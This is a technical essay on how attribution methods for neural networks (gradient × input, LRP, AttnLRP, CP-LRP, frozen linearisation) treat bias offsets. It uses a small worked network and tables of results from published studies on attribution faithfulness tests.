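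One could extend the method to bias parameters by fixing the ratio of each unit's output to its weighted sum before the bias is added. In the small network, unit A turns a sum of 3 into an output of 2, so its ratio is 2/3. Unit B turns 1 into 3, for a ratio of 3, and the output layer turns 7 into 6, for a ratio of 6/7. With these ratios fixed, the network has no additive constants left, and the feature scores are 7.43 and −1.43.

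These scores are the same as those from proportional sharing. Removing the last constants by freezing therefore divides them among the features too, and it is just as unstable when contributions nearly cancel.

### Changing the input

A frozen map reproduces the output at one input, but it isn't the derivative and can have the opposite sign. At z = −2, SiLU outputs −0.238 and the frozen slope is 0.119, which implies that raising z raises the output. But raising z to −1.9 lowers the output to −0.247, because the gate value increases while z is still negative.

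The attention example has the same problem. Its frozen score for the second token is −0.12, so one would expect the output to rise from 0.76 to 0.88 when that token's value is set to zero. Instead, the output falls to 0.73, because the attention weights change too. The query has a frozen score of zero, yet setting it to zero makes both attention weights 0.5 and reduces the output to 0. In a real transformer, the token that supplies the query usually has other paths to the output, so its total score needn't be zero, but the explanation still leaves out its effect on the attention weights.

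Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance from the input. He considers this less of a problem for language models, since their inputs are separate tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. This is a fair answer for tiny changes, but readers of an explanation often want to know what would happen if a word were different, and replacing a word changes the gates, divisors and attention weights throughout the model.

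If we take the attention weights as given, the frozen scores correctly describe which values the model added up, but they don't explain why it attended to those tokens. AttnLRP is meant to cover this by passing relevance back through softmax, which reintroduces the offset discussed earlier.

Arras and colleagues compared the two approaches on sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The correct explanation should point to the verb's subject. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

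| Model | Gradient × input | Attention frozen | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 29% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small | 26% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 69% | 88% |

Both alternatives freeze the normalisation layers, pass relevance unchanged through the activation functions, and perform far better than gradient × input. Freezing the attention weights as well made the results worse on BERT and Llama but slightly better on GPT-2. The pattern was the same in larger versions of all three models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain it. The evidence is therefore stronger for freezing normalisation layers than for freezing attention.

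### Many exact maps

Reproducing the output is a weak condition, as completeness is for feature scores, because at a single input x, adding any matrix M with Mx = 0 to the frozen matrix leaves the result unchanged. An error of 10⁻¹³ confirms that Golden's code does the algebra correctly, but different weights could pass the same test.

The choice arises whenever a layer multiplies two branches. Suppose the SiLU branch of a SwiGLU layer gives 0.731 and the other branch gives 2, so their product is 1.462. Golden's method assigns the whole product to the second branch. *LibraGrad* assigns half, 0.731, to each. Its theorem allows any two shares that add up to one, including ten times the product for one branch and minus nine times for the other.

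*LibraGrad* uses an equal split when both branches have complete decompositions, because this preserves information from both. Golden's split keeps a direct linear path through the layer, which makes it easy to write the whole model as a set of matrices. Freezing the SiLU branch makes sense if it controls how much of the other branch gets through. But the SiLU branch also depends on the input words, and if the evidence for a prediction lies mainly in that branch, Golden's method will credit other words instead.

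## Does the offset carry information about the particular input?

An explanation loses little by omitting an offset that is the same for every input, since a single note, such as "the model always adds 3", would cover it. But if the offset varies between inputs, it is part of the model's response to this particular input, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

In a ReLU network, the offset is constant within each linear region, so it depends only on which units are active. Different sets of active units can give the same offset. In the small network, it is −1 both when the two units are on and when both are off. A large network has so many regions that two photographs will rarely share one, so each photograph probably has its own offset. Experiments are needed to determine whether these offsets differ enough to matter.

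### Offsets that decide a classification

A classifier has one offset per class, and these can change the predicted class only if they differ from each other.

To see this in the small network, let f be the score of one class and give a second class the score g(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 1, which uses only unit A:

| Active units | Input | Weights times features (f, g) | Offsets (f, g) | Scores (f, g) |
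|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, 1) | 7, 9 | −1, −4 | 6, 5 |
| A only | (0, 3) | 6, 9 | −3, −4 | 3, 5 |
| B only | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| neither | (−3, 0) | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

At (2, 1), the weighted features sum to 7 for the first class and 9 for the second, but the network chooses the first because the first class's offset is 3 higher. At (0, 3), that offset is only 1 higher, which isn't enough to change the result, so the network chooses the second class.

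### Classifying with the weights or the offset alone

*Bias Also Matters*, the paper that introduced bias backpropagation, tests how much trained networks depend on their offsets. For each test image, Wang and colleagues split the network's output into the weights times the features and the offset. They then classified the images using both parts, only the weighted features, or only the offset. These three tests use the same trained network. For comparison, they also trained networks without bias parameters. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly (Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing in ten classes):

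| Dataset | Both parts | Weights only | Offset only | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

An offset that never changed would pick the same class for every image, so it would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. The offset alone is far more accurate than that on both CIFAR datasets, so in these networks it must vary with the input and carry information about the image's class.

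The weights-only results are harder to interpret. Leaving out the offset lowers accuracy by between 18.6 and 26.5 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias contributes to correct predictions. They explain that the weighted features sometimes give the right class only a small or even negative score, and the offset then raises it above the others. But a fixed offset could have the same effect. If a network always adds 5 to the score for "shirt" and its weights have adapted to this during training, dropping the 5 would cause mistakes even though it never depended on the image. This may partly explain the results on Fashion-MNIST, where the offset alone is a poor classifier but leaving it out lowers accuracy almost as much as on CIFAR-10.

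To separate the two explanations, one could keep each image's own weights but replace its offsets with each class's average offset over the whole dataset. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned to about 90.9%, the drop would come from a missing constant, but if it stayed near 71.5%, differences between the images' offsets would be responsible. In the small network, the average offsets over the four regions are −1 and −2.5. With these averages, the scores at (2, 1) are 6 and 6.5, which still give the wrong class, so classifying this input correctly requires its own offsets.

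### Relying on biases and needing them

Training without bias parameters lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, 4.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST, and Hesse and colleagues found similarly small losses on ImageNet. The much larger losses in the weights-only test are consistent with this, since that test leaves the offset out of a finished network, whose weights have no chance to adapt. It measures how much that network relies on the offset, while training without biases measures whether a network needs them at all. An explanation is about the network that someone actually uses, so reliance is the relevant measure.

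Both measurements exist for ResNet-50, one of the batch-normalised classifiers that fail without their biases. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) gradually shrank its biases to zero while training the network to match its original outputs, and the network kept more than 99% of its performance. The original network relied heavily on constants that it didn't need. For a photograph of a gazelle with a class score of 18.3, the activations times their gradients summed to a negative number at many layers, so the constants added after those layers contributed more than the entire score.

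Setting the bias parameters to zero changes more than leaving out the offset does, because it also changes the masks and therefore the weights of the local linear model. A diagram by Wang and colleagues shows that the regions are cones around the origin in a network without biases and convex polyhedra in a network with them. Their weights-only test keeps the original masks, so it isolates the effect of the constants better than zeroing the biases does.

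Most of the classifiers without batch normalisation stay accurate without their biases, but this doesn't mean that their offsets are tiny or constant. Grabska-Barwińska found that removing the biases shrank all the class scores for a given image by roughly the same factor, so their ranking stayed the same and the network only became less confident.

In VGG-16, the maps of activations times gradients also stayed nearly the same, with correlations above 0.95, which suggests that most of the masks did too. If so, the offset for each class is roughly a fixed fraction of that class's score and varies between images as much as the score does. The offset alone could then classify images well, but it would be redundant because the weighted features already give the same ranking. An accuracy test can therefore miss an offset that is large and specific to the image. In the earlier VGG-16 example, the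 offset made up about a third of the class score.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The offset can also depend on how familiar an input is. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that remove noise from photographs. Such a network outputs an image, so its offset is also an image, with one constant per pixel. The researchers measured the offset's overall size at different noise levels, averaged over 100 small photograph patches.

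When the training data covered noise with standard deviations from 0 to 100 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255), the offset stayed small and grew only slightly with the noise. When the training noise only went up to 30 or 55, the offset was small within that range, but beyond it the offset grew very rapidly and the networks became much worse at removing noise. Versions without additive constants generalised far better. One trained only on noise up to 10 still worked well at 90, where the version with constants failed.

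Mohan and colleagues attribute the failure to the offset. The versions without constants succeed, which supports this, but removing bias parameters also moves the units' thresholds, so the offset may not be the whole cause. For explaining predictions, measuring the offset on ordinary test images isn't enough. It may be negligible there but dominate on an unusual input, and unusual inputs are often the ones people want explained.

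### How large the offset is in language models

Many open language models have no bias parameters in their linear layers, so most of their offset must be implicit, and its size depends heavily on how the model is linearised.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) compared the sum of the attribution scores with the logit they were meant to explain, using 200 examples in which a model completes a factual sentence. For gradient × input, the normalised gap was 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.087. If a gap of 1 means a gap as large as the logit, the scores probably summed to almost zero and the offset made up nearly the whole output. Scores that summed to twice the logit would produce the same gap, but a sum near zero fits the effect of normalisation layers, whose gradient × input scores sum to zero.

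Their own method, which freezes the normalisation layers and uses the Taylor rule from AttnLRP for softmax, had a gap of 0.73. The softmax offsets took about 2.3% per layer, which would add up to 74% over the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in their experiments, so softmax probably explains nearly all of the gap. The gap disappears when the attention weights and gates are frozen as well, as in Golden's method. Under gradient × input, the offset therefore seems to vary from sentence to sentence about as much as the output does, but much of it comes from the linearisation rather than from a constant that the model adds.

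### An offset that encodes the question

A language model's offset can carry information about one part of a prompt and not another. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) approximates how a model gets from a subject to a related fact, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. The approximation multiplies the model's internal vector for the subject by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The matrix and the constant are averages over several examples of the same relation, so the constant depends on the relation but not on the particular subject.

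Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, took such maps apart. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and 24 athletes. They tested each map as a whole, then its constant alone, and then its constant combined with the subject term (the matrix times the subject's vector) from the other relation for the same subjects. For example, they added the constant for capitals to the subject term for largest cities. The table shows the number of correct answers:

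| Relation | Subjects | Whole map | Constant alone | Constant with the other subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 7 | 21 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 6 | 21 |

The constant alone never produced the right city. It was right for a few athletes, but that doesn't require information about the person, because many athletes share a sport or a position and one fixed answer will be right for some of them. The constant did, however, determine which property of the subject the map returned. When combined with the subject term for largest cities, the constant for capitals still produced 12 capitals.

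The constant is also large. Rohweder and colleagues multiplied the subject term by 3 in this experiment, because without scaling the constant dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. An explanation of why the model output "Canberra" could omit the constant if it only had to show how the answer depends on the country, but it would need the constant to show why the answer was a capital.

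The experiment can't show that a single subject's offset lacks information about that subject, because averaging over subjects removes most of what is specific to each one. The constant matters less for some relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that a map with no constant did nearly as well in GPT-J and Llama-7b for relations between forms of a word.

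### From the whole input to single features

An offset can depend on the input without being traceable to individual features. In the small network, the offset is +1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (1.5, 1.5), because unit A switches on and its bias contributes −2. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature alone to 1.5 switches the unit on and causes the entire change. Starting from (1.5, 1.5), setting either feature alone to zero leaves the offset unchanged, because the other feature keeps the unit on. The change attributed to each feature is therefore −2 or 0, depending on the starting point.

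The accuracy figures can't show how to divide the change among pixels, because they are computed using the offset as one number per class. An accuracy of 62.2% from the offset alone shows that the offset depends on the image, but not which pixels it depends on. The small drop in accuracy from training without biases is even less informative here, since those networks have no offset to trace.

A more direct experiment would hide one part of an image, run the network again and record how the difference between two classes' offsets changes. If the shares from bias backpropagation predicted these changes better than gradient × input scores did, that would be evidence for dividing the offset this way. The experiment would also have to hide parts in combination, because hiding them one at a time would miss cases like (1.5, 1.5), where either feature alone is enough.

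## Do different treatments give better explanations in tests?

The offset can decide a prediction, so its treatment may affect how well explanations perform in tests. Some experiments find large differences between treatments, but their results conflict on which is best, and some of the measures used favour one treatment by construction.

### Replacing a sensor reading

Park and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a driving model that combines a camera with radar or LiDAR (a laser scanner) to mark vehicles on a map seen from above. Their method, Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition, scores whole sensors instead of pixels and runs the network twice. The first run uses the real readings and records the ratio of output to input at every activation function and the variance in every layer normalisation. The second run keeps these values fixed so that the camera signal, the radar signal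 and the constants can pass through the network separately. The three resulting maps add up to the original output. If x₁ in the small network is the camera and x₂ is the radar, the camera, radar and constant parts at (2, 1) are 6, 1 and −1.

The researchers compared several ways of handling the constants in normalisation layers. The constant from batch normalisation can stay with the other constants or be split equally among the camera, the radar and the constants. Layer normalisation allows the same two options if its mean and variance are both fixed. A third option for layer normalisation fixes only the variance and subtracts each signal's own mean, which leaves no shared mean to assign.

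For the test, they replaced one sensor's reading with an unrelated one and kept the fixed numbers from the original run. That sensor's map should change, and the other sensor's map should stay the same. This table shows the correlation between a sensor's old and new maps after its own reading changed, so lower is better:

| Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation | Radar | Camera (with radar) | LiDAR | Camera (with LiDAR) |
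|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Separate | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Separate | Equal shares | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Separate | Own mean | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

With radar, equal sharing worked worst and subtracting each signal's own mean worked best. The ranking was less clear with LiDAR. Keeping the constants separate lowered the LiDAR correlation from 0.41 to 0.08 but raised the camera correlation from 0.48 to 0.60. In a model with all three sensors, subtracting each signal's own mean was still best for the camera and radar. For LiDAR, however, this method gave a correlation of 0.23 when the camera and LiDAR readings both changed, compared with 0.004 for keeping everything separate.

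Equal sharing has a built-in disadvantage in this test. Suppose the radar's map has four pixels and changes from (2, 0, 2, 0) to (2, 2, 0, 0), which gives a correlation of zero. Adding the same constant map, (2, 0, 0, 2), to both raises the correlation to 0.5, although neither the radar's effect nor the difference between the maps has changed. Park and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference, which is identical in the first two rows of the table (9.58 for radar and 38.89 for the camera beside it), so the gap between 0.50 and 0.15 comes entirely from the added constant. In the LiDAR model, the constant probably cancelled part of a pattern that the old and new camera maps had in common, which would explain why sharing it lowered the camera's correlation.

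The other half of the test is even less informative. The map of the unchanged sensor had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 with its old version in every row. This is almost guaranteed, because once the activation ratios are fixed, one sensor's signal can't affect another's. In the real network, it can. In the small network, changing the radar value x₂ from 1 to −2 changes its part from 1 to −2, which implies that the output falls from 6 to 3. The output actually falls only to 5, because unit A switches off. A stricter test would run the original network on the new readings and check whether the output changes as the parts implied.

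There is also a reason not to leave the constants separate. When Park and colleagues plotted the constants' map alone, it still picked out some vehicles. No sensor data enters that part in the second run, but the fixed activation ratios come from the real scene. They therefore tried two rules for dividing the constants at activation functions:

- The sum rule applies when the camera and radar signals have opposite signs. It gives the whole constant to the sensor whose signal has the same sign as the constant.
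- The ratio rule applies when both signals have the same sign. If the constant also has that sign, the stronger signal gets the larger share. If the constant has the opposite sign, the weaker signal does.

In the small network, the sum rule gives 8 for the camera, 1 for the radar and −3 for the constants. The ratio rule gives 5.33, −0.33 and 1. On the real camera-radar model, the radar correlation was 0.12 with the sum rule and 0.08 with the ratio rule, compared with 0.05 for the best option in the table. Dividing the constants did not improve separation, but the test measures only how separate the parts are, so it could hardly have shown a benefit.

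The same problem affects the results for a fusion model with attention. Attention multiplies camera features by radar features, and the method puts these products into the constants' part because they belong to neither sensor alone. The radar correlation is again lowest for the own-mean option, at 0.06, but a method can always make its sensor maps look cleaner by moving the sensors' joint effects into the constants' part.

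### Agreement with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and measures how much the output falls:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

A constant present in both outputs cancels, so this standard favours explanations that keep such constants out of the feature scores. If we remove a feature by setting it to zero, the small network's leave-one-out scores at (2, 1) are 6 and 1, the same as its gradient × input scores.

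*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare two ways of handling attention. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance back through softmax, where an offset absorbs part of it. CP-LRP, the method from Ali and colleagues, freezes the attention weights, so it needs no softmax offset. The models were BERT classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive, with single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB.

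You and colleagues masked one token at a time to get the leave-one-out scores. They also ran a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of their scores, once from the lowest up and once from the highest down. The deletion score is the difference between the two results, so higher is better:

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
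|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than the other LRP method does on SST, but the two methods barely differ on IMDB. Agreement with leave-one-out should be interpreted with care, because leave-one-out does worse than both LRP methods in the deletion tests (last row). On IMDB, this may be partly because the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores came from removing single tokens.

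You and colleagues also bypassed softmax in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, bypassing it in layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. Bypassing it in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than bypassing it in all twelve, while bypassing it in layers 1 to 5 gave only 0.26. They conclude that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only for the middle layers. The best correlation on IMDB, 0.30, came from bypassing softmax in the first seven to nine layers, and bypassing it in only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

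The deletion scores on SST are too unstable to distinguish AttnLRP from CP-LRP. Bypassing softmax in layers 2 to 12 gave a score of 0.98, but bypassing it in layer 1 as well reduced the score to 0.79. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 is small compared with this change of 0.19 from a single layer.

### Is the softmax offset to blame?

You et al. suggest two ways in which softmax could cause errors. One is that when all the logits are equal, LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even if they are close to zero and removing them would change nothing. AttnLRP's published rule doesn't do this, because it multiplies by the logit, so a logit of zero receives no relevance and the offset absorbs it. With logits of (0.01, 0.01) and a relevance of 1 on the first output, the logits receive 0.005 and −0.005. The criticism applies to a rule that divides the softmax offset equally, but Achtibat et al. had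 already rejected that rule.

They also suggest that a slope measured at the current logits can miss the effect of removing an input completely. This is true in principle, as in the earlier example with logits (5, 0). But the experiment can't confirm it, because CP-LRP changes more than the offset. It sends all of an attention layer's relevance, instead of half, through the information read from the tokens, and none through the queries and keys. A test of the offset alone would keep AttnLRP's split and change only what happens to the softmax remainder.

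You and colleagues divided each example's scores by their sum, which could also have affected the correlations because it reverses every sign if the sum is negative. That sum depends partly on how much relevance the offsets absorb, so a method could have a lower correlation even if its original scores ranked the tokens well.

Their evidence about multiplication is clearer. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, gradient × input gives 24 to each factor and leaves an offset of −48. AttnLRP removes this offset by splitting relevance equally at each multiplication, and the result depends on the order:

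| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

You et al. confirmed the problem on two small attention networks without softmax, which computed the same function of handwritten digits in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Keeping the offset separate would stop the scores from depending on the order of computation. In the example, it would also match leave-one-out exactly, but the factors' scores would add up to three times the output.

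### AttnLRP's own deletion tests

Achtibat and colleagues found a clear advantage for AttnLRP. They ran deletion tests on LLaMA 2-7b, using IMDB reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia. They also gave Mixtral 8x7b questions about a passage of text and checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Starting from CP-LRP, they switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

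| Rules | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Also in gated feedforward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Also in routing layers | – | – | 96% |

Routing layers, which only Mixtral has, use softmax to choose which parts of the network process a token. The standard errors on LLaMA 2 are at most 0.13, so random variation between texts doesn't explain the gains. But only about half of AttnLRP's advantage on LLaMA 2 comes from attention. Much of the rest comes from the gated layers, where CP-LRP treats one of two multiplied branches as constant and AttnLRP gives relevance to both. The attention result comes from using the softmax rule and the equal split of products together, so it doesn't show that keeping a softmax offset helps.

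For image models, the rule used for linear layers matters far more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's output. Switching from CP-LRP with the γ-rule to AttnLRP raised the score only to 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing softmax in vision transformers when speed is important.

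The question-answering test has a different weakness. It assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't entirely accurate. The model also has to use the question and the surrounding text, so a faithful explanation should give them some of the credit.

### Why the tests disagree

Leave-one-out and deletion tests can rank methods differently because features are often redundant. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two features, both equal to 1. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, but removing both reduces the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a long film review may contain ten phrases that each reveal the reviewer's opinion. Each phrase then gets a low leave-one-out score, but a deletion test eventually removes all ten.

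Deletion tests have the opposite weakness, since after many removals the input no longer resembles anything in the training data. How a test removes features also matters. You et al. used BERT's attention mask to hide a token, while Achtibat et al. set its embedding (the vector that represents it) to zero. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

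The same type of test can favour different methods on different models, as the verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues did. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) chose the LRP rules separately for each of three models of cell data, using the same test each time, which hides genes in order of their relevance.

Many tests can't distinguish some treatments of the offset. Deletion tests use only the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Splitting the final offset equally among the features therefore gives the same result as leaving it out. Correlation with leave-one-out is also unaffected, unless dividing by the sum changes the signs. In the small network, gradient × input, proportional sharing and option 1 of bias backpropagation would all have the same deletion score, because all three rank x₁ first.

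The evaluation in *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time series, has a similar limitation. Its faithfulness test used only the total credit in each region of a series, so redistributing credit within regions left the score identical to three decimals. The redistribution did affect how precisely the explanation located the important points. Two explanations can therefore tie in a faithfulness test because the test doesn't measure the difference between them.

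Checking that scores add up to the output doesn't help much either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that LRP conserves relevance, apart from what biases and stabilising terms absorb. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says some LRP rules can give relevance to a feature that has no effect.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Artificial models avoid some of these problems because their designers know what each feature does. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides such models with correct attributions, which it defines relative to a baseline. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5 at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are 6 and 1, and the 5 cancels. Any rule that divides the 5 between the features is wrong under this definition, so the benchmark can test whether a method follows the convention but cannot test the convention itself.

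There doesn't appear to be a benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the treatment of the offset. One could be built from pairs of networks that have the same gradient and offset at the tested input but get the offset from different sources. For example:

- P(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5·ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 5·ReLU(x₂ − 2)
- Q(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5

At (1, 3), both networks output 8, with a gradient of (3, 0) and an offset of 5. Setting x₂ to zero lowers P's output to 3 but leaves Q's at 8. The offset therefore comes from x₂ in P and from no feature in Q.

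Gradient × input gives (3, 0) for both networks, so it misses the effect of x₂ in P. Proportional sharing correctly gives (3, 5) for P, but it gives (8, 0) for Q, which wrongly attributes a constant to x₁. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the correct answers, (3, 5) for P and (3, 0) for Q, as does a rule that divides only the biases of hidden units. Integrated gradients has an advantage here because the correct answer is defined by setting features to zero. A fairer test would replace the features with several other values and check whether each explanation predicts the resulting changes.
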